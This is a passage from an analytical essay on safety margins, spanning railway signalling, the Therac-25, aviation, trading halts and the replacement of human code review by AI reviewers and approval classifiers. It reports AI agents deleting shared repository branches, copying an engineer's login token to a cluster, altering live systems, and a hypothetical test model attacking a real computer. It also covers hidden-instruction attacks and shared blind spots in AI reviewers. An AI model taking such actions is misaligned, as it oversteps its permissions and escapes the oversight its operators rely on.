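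The measure against common-cause failure had introduced a new failure, because C could keep trains moving with part of their protection missing. If corrupted data had stopped all three computers instead, the railway would probably have halted, which is disruptive but usually safe. MTR's own investigation panel, whose report appears in the Legislative Council's *2019年3月18日港鐵荃灣綫新信號系統測試事故* (2019), counted it as a separate error that nothing prevented C from taking control without its crossover data. A check for that data would have left the trains stationary and made the failed rebuilding obvious.

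### Why testing missed the error

The contractor had tested the shared software thoroughly and, according to the panel, did not repeat those tests on C because C ran the same software. But the 2017 change had made C's data different. The design documents did not list the crossover data among the items withheld from C, so nobody wrote a test for rebuilding that data. After the accident, EMSD reproduced the collision in simulators using the same software. Simulating a takeover by C with trains on conflicting routes would probably have revealed the error before the accident.

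Successful tests had also given false reassurance. MTR had completed eight other drills since February without a collision, and engineers had been checking since October 2018 that C could take over. The final drill was originally planned with four trains instead of 34. The panel concluded that any two trains could have collided and that using 34 only made the fault more likely to show up.

A safety assessor hired by MTR had warned in February and March 2019 that the likelihood of an unsafe event was unacceptably high. But the assessor's job was to judge whether the system was ready for passengers, and it never advised MTR to stop the drills. An independent software audit due in February was late, though EMSD's consultants thought it might have missed the error anyway. Roderick Smith, one of EMSD's experts, pointed out that a simulation can test only the situations its designers have imagined.

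MTR still used the old signalling to control passenger trains during the day while it tested the new system, so the collision damaged trains and disrupted service for two days but did not endanger passengers. Replacing the old system took much longer than planned. RTHK's *New Tsuen Wan Line signalling system may come in 2025* (2022) reported that the new one would enter service in 2025 at the earliest.

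### What accident reports can establish

An investigation can prove that a particular failure is possible, especially if investigators can reproduce it. After the second accident at Tyler, the hospital's physicist practised the operator's keystrokes until he could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL had told both Tyler and Yakima that the machine could not cause an overdose, and one demonstration disproved that.

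The causes of three of the six Therac-25 overdoses remain unknown. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation, so only partial information is available about how AECL developed the software.

First explanations can also be wrong. On the day of the Joo Koon collision, officials said that the second train had detected a three-car train instead of a six-car one and misjudged the distance (Malay Mail, 2017). They later withdrew that account, attributed the collision to the lost zone, and revised the distance between the trains from 10.7 m to 36 m. Investigators may also have their own interests. EMSD agreed with MTR's panel about the programming error, but complained that the panel had concentrated on the contractor and left out MTR's role in supervising the project.

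Even a complete accident report cannot show how often a failure occurs. Suppose the 500 patients treated at Tyler before the first accident had 20 sessions each. Two overdoses in about 10,000 sessions would be a rate of 1 in 5,000. Tyler is known for its overdoses, so a rate from Tyler alone would probably be too high for the machine in general. But some overdoses elsewhere may have gone unrecognised. Leveson and Turner cite US government auditors who found that the FDA learned of fewer than 1% of deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

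Studying only accidents can also make a method look worse than it is. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson (2017) says that engineers still often replace hardware safeguards with software. She adds that in every software-related accident she had studied, someone had used a probability calculation to persuade decision makers that the accident could not happen. That is good reason to distrust such a calculation when it is the only argument for removing a safeguard. But we can't tell from these cases how many similar calculations were right, because investigators study only the accidents that happened.

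### The accidents that software prevents

Accidents that software prevents are rarely reported. The Therac-25's computer compared the settings an operator had made by hand with the prescription typed at the console, and blocked treatment if they differed. This check may have caught many human mistakes, but Leveson and Turner's account includes no count of them. Accidents also happened under old railway signalling. Singapore's metro had one earlier collision between trains, at Clementi in 1993, long before the new signalling was installed.

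*Causes for Joo Koon station, Hong Kong MTR incidents different* (Chua, 2019), written for Singapore's Land Transport Authority, gives some evidence in favour of the newer systems. Chua reported that 86 metros in 40 countries used versions of the Thales system. On Singapore's two converted lines, the average distance between failures rose from 115,000 train-kilometres in 2017 to 556,000 in 2018.

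These figures measure reliability. A train that stops unnecessarily counts as a failure, but a missing protected zone may go unnoticed until another train approaches. Fewer breakdowns can still improve safety, because staff less often have to move trains under unusual conditions like those at Joo Koon. It is uncertain how much of the improvement came from the new signalling, because tests of the new system had caused disruptions in 2017 and engineers were renewing other parts of the railway at the same time.

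Judging whether moving zones have made metros safer would require comparing collisions per train-kilometre before and after the change. Chua gave no such figures, and collisions between trains, like those between airliners, are so rare that collecting enough data from a single line could take decades.

Combining the records of all 86 metros would be quicker, but Chua stressed that no two of these systems are identical, because Thales adapts the software to each railway. A good worldwide record would support the general method of moving zones, but it would be much weaker evidence about a standby computer that only one line uses, or about software the supplier changed last month.

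## Human approval of code changes and agent actions: surveys and incident reports

The Therac-25 lost interlocks that were independent of its software. In software companies, the safeguard that AI is now replacing is usually a colleague who has to approve a change before it takes effect. Most of the evidence is companies' accounts of their own practice, a survey, and disputed reports of outages.

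### What a second approval does

Programmers usually submit their work as a *pull request*, a proposed change that colleagues can read before anyone merges it into the shared code. Many companies require at least one colleague to approve it first. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, says review has two purposes, finding problems before they reach users and spreading knowledge of the code through the team. Required approval also deters misuse, because a dishonest employee, or an intruder with a stolen password, cannot change the product alone. It also slows changes, because each one must wait until someone has read it.

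Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, argues that code review used to keep pace with code writing by luck. Experienced engineers read code faster than beginners wrote it, so nobody had to plan for it. An AI agent can now write a thousand lines in less time than a person takes to read a paragraph.

When AI writes the code, reviewers have much less need to look for slips, because an agent does not get tired and can rerun the tests after every edit. But it can still misunderstand what somebody wants. In one case from Anthropic's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. The commands presumably ran without error, so an automatic check for failed commands would have found nothing wrong, but a colleague who knew what the engineer meant could have objected.

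Spreading knowledge of the code becomes more important as AI takes over writing and reviewing it. When one person wrote each change and another reviewed it, at least two people had some understanding of it. If AI does both jobs, there may be nobody who understands the change. The Claude Code team says that none of its members keeps a complete picture of the code in mind, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). This may work well as long as an AI can explain the code when something breaks, but it is riskier if the AI is unavailable or caused the problem.

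The need to deter misuse also remains. A dishonest employee can ask an agent for a harmful change instead of writing it, and an outsider can hide instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. If the only approval comes from another AI, the attacker needs to deceive only the two AIs.

Code review was not introduced to slow things down, but the delay gives a fault time to appear before many other changes arrive. According to Wang, the number of changes to Anthropic's main code store rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. If a fault takes two hours to appear and changes arrive evenly around the clock, about 200 other changes would follow it at the May rate and about 2,500 at the September rate. Engineers would have many more changes to search through for the cause, and more of the later changes might depend on the faulty one.

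### How Anthropic reviews Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and Claude now writes about 90% of the product's own code. The team keeps it in a separate store from the company's main code. It tries to spend as little human time on review as it can without causing more incidents or more *reverts*, in which engineers undo a change after merging it. Wang describes these stages:

1. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh context.
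2. Automatic tests run again on the pull request. A failure blocks the merge.
3. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on whether each finding is real. A separate AI review looks for security problems. Unresolved findings from either review also block the merge.
4. A classifier, meaning a model that sorts changes by risk, decides whether zero, one or two people must approve. Changes to some files always need a person.
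5. The tests run once more on the latest version of the code with the change applied.
6. Anthropic's employees use the new version first, and the company then releases it gradually. If something goes wrong, engineers can switch a feature off or revert the change.

The team's goal is for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author.

Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. These are good results, but users are affected by the number of bad changes as well as the share, and the number can rise while the share falls. For example, if the team had merged 1,000 changes in a month and reverted 50, doubling the changes and cutting the share by 40% would mean reverting 60 out of 2,000.

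Counting reverts also leaves out faults that nobody notices and can leave out those fixed by switching a feature off. Better models or smaller changes could also have lowered the share, whatever the review process. The figures are decent evidence that relaxing human approval did not cause a rush of obvious failures over one summer, but much weaker evidence about rare or slow failures.

Claude Code had gradually worsened earlier in the year. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced complaints about its answers to three separate changes: a new default for how much reasoning the product did, an attempt to save computing that discarded earlier reasoning, and an instruction to be less wordy. Anthropic had been investigating the complaints for a month. Changes like these can pass every test because the product still runs and only its judgement gets worse. If the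 team was using the affected version to check its own work, the same fault would have weakened both new code and its first review.

The AI reviewers have also had problems. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. InfoQ adds that a reviewer spent most of its effort on existing code, and that the team acknowledges it still lacks one control.

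The team turns each past incident into a test case and accepts a change to the AI reviewer only if its score rises. Vaughan (2026), in *The 80% Threshold*, relays an Anthropic estimate that automated review would have caught about a third of past bugs that reached users. These bugs had all passed the checks in place at the time, so catching a third of them would be a real gain. But the sample excludes every bug that a human reviewer had already stopped, so it supports adding AI review to human review and cannot show what would happen without the human reviewer. That would require testing how many of the bugs caught by people the AI also catches.

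### Reviewers that share a model

The voting in the third stage is meant to filter out false alarms, and all the voters are Claude. A programmer writing as paddo (2026) objects in *Claude Reviewing Claude* that if Claude has a blind spot, "five Claudes share it". The experiments on models' shared errors make that a reasonable worry.

Paddo has a model from a second company review changes after Claude has reviewed them. Logs from 20 September to 27 October include 51 of these second reviews for changes that Claude had already passed. The second model found at least one real bug in 45 of them and a serious one in 29. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment service timed out, and another let one user read someone else's files.

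Paddo calls these numbers rough. Some of the code changed between the two reviews, so a few bugs were new rather than missed. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews with serious findings. The logs also include no second review by Claude of the same changes. Any further review might have found something, even one by the same model.

Paddo's separate tests partly address that doubt. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four attempts, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. A second review by the same model would probably have missed the same thing. On another change, models from every company failed, so using a different model does not always help.

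Claude, the first reviewer, judged about a quarter of the second models' findings to be wrong. Having Claude make that decision saves time, but it also gives Claude the final say on its own mistakes. If Claude dismissed a correct finding because of the same blind spot that made it miss the bug, the finding would be logged as a false alarm.

### From advice to approval

When Anthropic released its AI reviewer to customers in March 2026, its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* stated that the reviewer would not approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". By November, Anthropic was offering a way for Claude to approve them. Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, reported that Claude Ship, a set of agents for reviewing pull requests, had launched as a public trial.

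Part of it lets a company set how many people must approve a change to each part of its code, and where Claude may approve. The guide to this feature, Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, gives the example of two people for billing code, and one person for sample test data once the AI review passes. It also lists ways in which a change can merge without the review that a company may think it has:

- The author can count as one of the required people, so a rule that asks for one person may involve nobody else.
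- If the rule asks for no people, a change written by a bot can merge when no person has looked at it.
- Claude's approval can satisfy a separate rule on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, requiring one approval.
- Unless the company links approval to the AI review, Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed.

The GitHub rule shows how a safety margin can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. A company may have required "one approval" when only people could give one. After the company turns on AI approvals, the same rule no longer guarantees that a second person has approved the change. According to paddo, the Claude Code team itself never counts an agent's approval as a person's.

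Companies can first run their policy in an "observe mode", which shows its decisions without enforcing them. They can then find such gaps before anything merges, much as the silent run at the London screening sites revealed a shift in recall rates.

Other companies have relaxed approval in similar ways. *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a system that uses a model to predict how likely each code change is to cause an incident. Meta at first allowed automatic approval only for changes up to the 25th percentile of predicted risk. Raising the cutoff to the 50th percentile increased what Vaughan calls the automation yield to about 60%, reportedly without breaching the company's safety limits. Anthropic's customer guide, *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, recommends reserving human review for regulated and critical code.

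Sorting changes by risk makes sense, because a spelling correction and a change to the payment system do not need the same scrutiny. But if the classifier wrongly rates a dangerous change as safe, the person who might have caught the problem never reviews it. The Claude Code team limits this danger by always requiring human review for some files, including those for billing and automatic updates, regardless of the classifier's rating. A fixed list cannot cover every dangerous change.

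### A survey of engineers and managers

The publication LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe to find out how common these practices are, and 325 of them completed the survey. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reported the results.

In the survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on AI coding agents to review the code those agents had written. Only 14% said their organisations had clearly defined standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently. Another 42% said their organisations applied their guidelines inconsistently, and 42% said the decision was left to each team.

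In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it, so in many places AI review is evidently an extra check and not a replacement for human review. And 74% said a person always or usually verified what an AI reviewer flagged. That verification removes false alarms but does not catch bugs the AI failed to flag. Missed findings were also the harder problem for the radiologists who checked an AI's marks.

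Many organisations would find it hard to tell whether relaxing review had done any damage. Only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracked defects that reached users, while 30% said it tracked how much AI it used. When asked who is accountable if one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automatic system merges it, 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% named the person who approved it.

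The survey's sponsor sells a separate code reviewer, so it benefits if readers think review is in trouble, and especially if they doubt agents that review their own code. People who answer a survey on code review may also be unusually interested in the subject. The survey is useful for showing that practice varies widely and that few teams measure the results, but its exact percentages may not hold for the whole industry.

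### The case for fewer approvals

Removing human approval reduces safety little if the approver was not reading the changes carefully. Before Anthropic introduced its AI reviewer, 16% of its pull requests received substantive comments, and afterwards 54% did. Some of the other 84% had presumably needed no comment. But the company said that output per engineer had tripled in a year and that customers reported that many changes were only skimmed.

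In the LeadDev survey, 58% of respondents said they understood the intent of the AI-generated code they reviewed but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests, which can be automated. Only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system. Most respondents (67%) said pull requests had grown, and 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

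Hiring more reviewers would not solve this at the largest scale. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each of the 30,000 changes that reach Anthropic's main code repository in a day, the work would take 5,000 hours, or an eight-hour day for 625 people.

Approving an agent's actions one at a time raises the same difficulty more often. Many coding agents ask the user before they run a command or edit a file. Cursor, which makes one, says that after enough requests people stop reading carefully, so their approval means less. Both Cursor and Anthropic now offer a mode in which a classifier decides whether an action is safe enough to go ahead. Anthropic's version checks both what Claude reads and what it does. Anthropic's incident log includes cases in which one agent copied an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster and another tried to alter the structure of a live database.

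A calculation with invented numbers shows how asking for approval less often could be safer. Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a day, and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. The user sees a dangerous request about every ten days, but approves most requests out of habit and catches only 30% of the dangerous ones. Now suppose a classifier sends the user only five requests a day, including 90% of the dangerous ones, and the user reads these carefully enough to catch 80%. This stops 72% of dangerous actions, more than twice the original 30%, with 95 fewer interruptions a day.

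On these numbers, the new arrangement is better as long as the classifier passes more than about 38% of the dangerous actions on to the user. That is a low bar, and a strong argument against asking about everything. But a classifier may miss every request of a certain kind, whereas an inattentive user misses dangerous requests more or less at random. If thousands of people rely on the same classifier, they all lose protection against that kind of action.

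The argument is also mainly about catching errors, but approval has other uses. A colleague who only skims a change still learns that it exists, and a dishonest employee still has to get it past someone. A company that drops approval because it catches few bugs would need another way to keep colleagues informed and guard against dishonest employees. CodeRabbit addresses part of this by keeping a record for each engineer. Most low-risk changes at the company merge without a human reviewer, but an engineer who ships risky changes without asking for a review loses that freedom until their record improves.

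### Amazon's outages

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending, failed in one of the company's 39 regions. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times reported the following February that Amazon's AI coding tools had caused at least two AWS outages. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, a critical commentary, states that in the December outage Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, deleted and replaced part of a live system. The Financial Times also reported that the engineers involved had gone ahead without the approval from a second person that Amazon normally requires.

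Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It called the outage extremely limited and denied that a second outage had affected AWS.

The two accounts of the December incident are largely compatible. An agent can tear down a live system only if somebody has given it access, so the incident may have required both the permissions mistake and the agent's drastic choice. A person with the same access might have done the same, but an engineer who knew the system would probably have looked for a smaller repair first. Afterwards Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, evidently because it thought a second person would help prevent a repeat.

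A larger failure followed in early March 2026, when Amazon's shopping website and app were down for nearly six hours and customers could not complete purchases. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relayed reports of four high-severity incidents in one week. Dave Treadwell, the executive responsible for the shopping site's infrastructure, called staff to a meeting about them. The briefing note, which the Financial Times saw, described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Amazon has disputed much of the coverage.

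| Point in dispute | What the press reported | What Amazon says |
|---|---|---|
| Role of AI in the March outages | An early version of an internal document named AI-assisted changes as a factor, and someone deleted this before the meeting | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| Cause of that one incident | The note mentioned new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established" | An engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error spread too far |
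| New sign-off rule | Junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes | Amazon introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools |

The two sides may disagree about AI's role partly because they are counting different things. Amazon was describing outages within about a week, while the deleted wording, as Roytburg relays it, described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. "AI-assisted" is also broader than "AI-written", since it includes commands an engineer types on an AI's advice. Both statements could be accurate, but Amazon has not published its internal reviews of the earlier incidents, so outsiders cannot tell how many involved AI or whether AI made them more likely.

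The accounts of the sign-off rule are harder to reconcile. The Financial Times, in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, attributes the rule to Treadwell's briefing note, while Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements false. The rule might already have existed, or Treadwell might have proposed it and Amazon might not have adopted it. CNBC, which also obtained internal documents, reported that Treadwell planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping site. That could mean more approvals, slower releases or both.

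A second approver reading the engineer's change would catch the error only if they knew that the wiki page was outdated. An AI reviewer that consulted the same wiki would probably agree with the bad advice.

It is also unclear whether the usual approvals would have prevented the outages. Published accounts do not show how many similar changes went through without a second person's approval and caused no harm, or how many faulty changes a second person had approved.

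### Isolation in place of approval

Some agents work without anyone approving their actions because they are supposed to be unable to affect the outside world. In cybersecurity tests, for example, developers have a model attack practice computers to measure its skill. The main safety barrier in these tests is isolation from the internet.

Suppose the instructions for such a test tell the model that its surroundings are a simulation, but someone accidentally left the practice network connected to the internet. If the model then finds a real company's computer, it may attack that too.

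A well-behaved model may not be a reliable second safeguard. It may not stop when it reaches a stranger's computer, because its instructions give it reason to think it is in a simulation where it can't do harm. That is true only if the isolation works, so the model's restraint and the isolation both depend on somebody having set up the test correctly.

A developer could ask a person to approve each outside contact, though in a long test the requests could soon become routine. Cutting the connection does not depend on a person's attention or the model's judgement, but the tests then reveal less about how the model behaves on the live internet, where customers will use it.

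## How regulators and engineers decide whether a margin can shrink

Every safeguard uses money or time that could protect people elsewhere, so nobody can keep all of them. One way to choose is to calculate how much money or time a margin uses for each accident it prevents. But a margin may also protect against mistakes in that calculation.

### What a margin costs

In the United States, a child under two may fly on a parent's lap. Requiring a separate child seat would add a margin for a rough landing or a crash. In 2003 the paediatrician Thomas Newman and two colleagues estimated that such a rule would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year. If it cost each family $200 per round trip, each death prevented would cost about $1.3 billion. Some families would also drive to avoid buying another ticket, and driving is more dangerous. If more than about 5 to 10% of families drove instead, the extra road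 deaths would outnumber the deaths prevented in the air. The FAA decided against the rule in 2005.

American transport regulators value preventing a death at about $13 million. By that standard, the $1.3 billion spent on child seats could save about 100 people if it were spent elsewhere. The calculation is fairly reliable because road deaths are common and well recorded.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, apply similar reasoning to human oversight of AI. They multiply the chance that the system fails, the chance that the failure causes harm at a given level of automation, and the average cost of that harm. They then add the costs of automation and oversight, and the best level of automation is the one with the lowest total.

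Suppose a company makes a million automated decisions a year and 100 of them are wrong. A human check costs $2 per decision and catches 80 of the errors. If an error costs $5,000, the company spends $2 million to prevent $400,000 of losses and should drop the check. If an error costs $50,000, the check prevents $4 million of losses and is worth keeping.

The estimate of harm is the weak point. A year of ordinary errors gives a good average for errors that happen one at a time, but it may not include a faulty update that makes 10,000 decisions wrong in an afternoon.

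### Lifeboats for an unsinkable ship

The *Titanic* had sixteen watertight compartments and could stay afloat with four of them flooded. Hansson recounts that people therefore believed it was unsinkable, and that it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. About 1,500 people died when it sank in 1912.

Hansson then imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis puts the chance of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved. He argues that a good engineer should install them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong, and leaving them out could then be disastrous.

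Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made a similar point with numbers in 2010. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a ship sinking at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is badly flawed and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 1 in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. Making the original analysis more precise would hardly change the result. Lifeboats that seemed to cost $1 billion per life saved would cost about $1 million, which is well worth paying.

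This argument is strongest when the calculated risk is extremely small and few accidents have tested it. The makers of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine estimated the probability of one type of failure at 1 in 100 billion, but their calculation left out software errors. The argument matters much less for a risk like road travel, where a serious mistake in the calculation would soon show up in the accident figures.

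### How much is enough

One could object that Hansson's argument has no stopping point. If the analysis of the hull may be wrong, the analysis of the lifeboats may be wrong too, and the same reasoning would justify a second set of lifeboats, then a third.

The numbers above can help engineers decide when to stop adding safeguards. A second set of lifeboats helps only when the first fails. If the first set saves 90% of those who need it, a second set at the same price can save at most a ninth as many people, at a cost of at least $9 million per life. The cost per life is much higher if the same problem disables both sets. When the *Lusitania* sank in 1915, it leaned so far to one side that the crew could not launch many of its boats, and more boats of the same kind would have had the same trouble. Another safeguard is therefore much easier to justify if it works differently from the last one.

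But the result depends heavily on the chance of a bad flaw in the analysis, which nobody can measure. If that chance is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, even the first set of lifeboats costs about $90 million per life saved and fails the test. Hansson leaves the decision to the engineer's judgement, supported by calculation. This allows for dangers that have no meaningful probability, but outsiders will find the judgement hard to check, and a cautious engineer could use it to defend almost any margin.

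Extra margin can also be dangerous. In July 1915 the passenger ship *Eastland* rolled over at its dock in Chicago, killing 844 people. The ship was already unstable, and about three weeks earlier its owners had made it more top-heavy by adding lifeboats and rafts, partly in response to safety laws that followed the *Titanic*.

Aircraft regulators combine the two approaches. A failure that would cause a catastrophe must have a calculated probability of about 1 in a billion per flight hour or less. European and American rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. This second rule requires a backup without anyone having to estimate how likely the analysis is to be wrong. It also limits how many backups a designer must provide.

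### Why spare margin gets used up

Even a well-justified cut can go further than planned. David Woods, an American researcher on safety in complex systems, describes a "law of stretched systems", which he credits to Larry Hirschhorn. When an improvement gives an organisation slack, pressure to produce more leads it to use that slack for extra output, until it is again working near its limit.

An experiment with taxis in Munich in the 1980s fits this pattern. Some of the taxis had anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering while braking hard, and the rest had ordinary brakes. Over three years, the two groups had about the same number of accidents. Observers posing as passengers found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took sharper turns and left themselves less room.

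Woods's law is a tendency with many exceptions. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, cut fatal single-vehicle crashes in the United States by a third or more. Drivers may have offset some of the benefit by driving faster, but clearly not all of it, probably in part because they rarely notice the system working.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained in 1997 how an organisation can approach danger without anyone deciding to. He pictured its daily work as moving within three boundaries, which mark the points where it goes bankrupt, overloads its staff or has an accident. Managers steer away from bankruptcy and staff steer away from overwork, so the work drifts towards the accident boundary. People usually feel costs and workload every day, but they may not see the accident boundary until they cross it.

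The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep. The officer responsible for checking them had to be on the bridge at about the same time, and managers were pressing crews to leave early. The captain assumed the doors were shut unless someone told him otherwise. Captains had asked for a warning light, but the company had not fitted one. Each shortcut had saved a little time and had usually done no harm.

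*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) links this kind of drift to neglected maintenance, and counts following procedures as maintenance even when they seem unnecessary. It also describes how business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on new flight-control software for its 737 MAX. Boeing argued that the system's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of safety, although the two versions differed in important ways. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

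*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes a growing gap between how much people rely on an AI system and how much reliance the evidence justifies. Months of satisfactory answers increase reliance, and severe failures may be too rare to correct it.

The evidence for drift comes mostly from accident investigations, so it cannot show how often organisations notice the drift and turn back.

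### Tightly coupled systems

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that such accidents are most likely in systems whose parts interact in ways operators cannot easily follow and which are *tightly coupled*, meaning that one event leads quickly to the next with little slack between them. Spare time, distance or stock loosens the coupling. A factory with a week's supply of parts can keep running through a late delivery, but one with an hour's supply has to stop.

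Perrow's main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control system's signal to close the valve had turned off an indicator light, so operators thought the valve had closed. They then reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted.

Automated trading can be coupled even more tightly. On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software with an error that reactivated old code. According to Srivastava and Sah, the firm lost $440 million in the 45 minutes before staff stopped the code. They calculate that closer human oversight would have cut the expected loss by 83%, but this figure is illustrative because they assume how much oversight would have helped. They also treat the actual loss as the average loss from such an installation, so they put the chance of failure at 98%.

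Perrow also warned that safety devices make a system more complex and can cause accidents themselves. Engineers had added a piece of metal to the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit as a safety feature. In 1966 it came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. The standby computer that let two trains collide in Hong Kong is a more recent case.

Other researchers have pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. They credit training, spare staff and a willingness to report mistakes. Kroll and colleagues object to the idea that disasters come from unforeseeable interactions, because people inside the organisation often knew of the danger. Before the *Challenger* space shuttle exploded in 1986, for example, some engineers knew that its rubber seals could fail. Perrow's theory is more useful for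 identifying where losing slack would be dangerous than for predicting how many accidents will follow.

### Trading halts after the flash crash

Regulators can restore safety margins to a fast system, as they have in stock markets. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American investment firm used a program to sell futures worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling rate by trading volume, regardless of price. Other automated traders bought and resold the same contracts, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, most of it within minutes.

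The existing market-wide halt did not trigger, but at 2:45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. That was a long time for the programs involved, and enough for buyers to return. Prices steadied and soon began to recover.

From June 2010, American exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. A system that also prevents trades too far from the recent price began replacing these pauses in 2013. Regulators also lowered the threshold for halting the whole market, so that a 7% fall stops trading for 15 minutes. These market-wide halts occurred four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed each time.

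Trading halts do not always help. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading in individual securities almost 1,300 times. Many of the pauses were in funds that hold a basket of shares, which traders found hard to price when some of those shares were not trading. China introduced a market-wide halt on 4 January 2016 and abandoned it within a week. A 5% fall paused trading and a 7% fall ended it for the day, and many investors apparently hurried to sell before the second limit. Halts are also triggered by price moves, so they may do little to stop one firm from losing money through its own faulty orders, as Knight Capital did.

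This margin was easier to add because the crash was public, the pauses did little to disrupt normal trading, and the rules applied to every exchange, so none lost business by adopting them. A single company that slows down its AI agents could lose business to competitors that don't.

Regulators have also restored margins elsewhere. On 29 September 2026, the FAA withdrew an exemption that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets certified for two pilots (Htin, 2026, *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*). The exemption had lasted 40 years, and its removal affects about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*).

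### How aircraft engineers look for shared failures

Kroll and colleagues, drawing on Perrow, warn that multiplying the small failure probabilities of separate parts creates a false sense of control. The calculated probability can be far too low if one cause can disable several parts together.

Aircraft engineers check for this in three ways before certification:

- A *zonal analysis* goes through the aircraft area by area to find parts that could damage one another because they are close together.
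- A *particular risks analysis* considers outside events such as fire, lightning, a bird strike or a burst tyre.
- A *common-mode analysis* takes each place where the safety calculation multiplies probabilities and asks whether the parts share a specification, software, supplier, maintenance procedure or anything else that could make them fail together.

The crash of United Airlines flight 232 in 1989 shows why the location of backup systems matters. The DC-10 had three separate hydraulic systems, but their pipes ran close together in the tail. When a disk in the tail engine burst, fragments disabled all three and the pilots lost their normal flight controls. The crash killed 112 of the 296 people on board.

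When engineers find a shared cause of failure, they can separate the parts or make them different. The Airbus A320 has two types of main flight-control computer, made by different manufacturers with different processors. Each computer has one unit that issues commands and another, running a different program, that checks them. If the two units disagree, another computer takes over.

Boeing planned to have separate teams write programs for the 777 to the same specification. The teams asked so many questions about the specification that Boeing concluded they were no longer independent. It instead used the same source code with three kinds of processor and three compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions. This protects against faults in the processors and compilers, but not against mistakes in the source code.

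Different programs can also share a faulty specification. In 2008 an Airbus A330 flown by Qantas twice pitched sharply downwards off Western Australia, injuring at least 119 people. One sensor unit had sent false readings in a pattern that the flight-control computers' method for filtering out bad data could not handle.

### Where these methods carry over to AI

A company that wants one AI model to check another can ask most of the same questions.

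| Shared cause in an aircraft | Equivalent for two AI models | Can the company using them find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply or location | The same cloud provider or network | Usually |
| Sensor data | The same documents or search results | Yes |
| Specification | The same instructions or written policy | Yes |
| Maintenance | Updates on the same day, or settings made by the same person | Usually |
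| Design | The same underlying model, or one model trained on the other's answers | Sometimes |
| Manufacturing | Similar training data and methods | Rarely |

The last two rows are the hardest, because a company that buys access to a model cannot inspect most of its training data. Even two models with no known connection may make the same mistake, as AI-written programs did in experiments. Nobody can trace a particular behaviour of a language model back to a written requirement, as engineers can with a line of flight software. A provider may also update its model every few weeks, whereas certified flight software stays the same until engineers have assessed a change.

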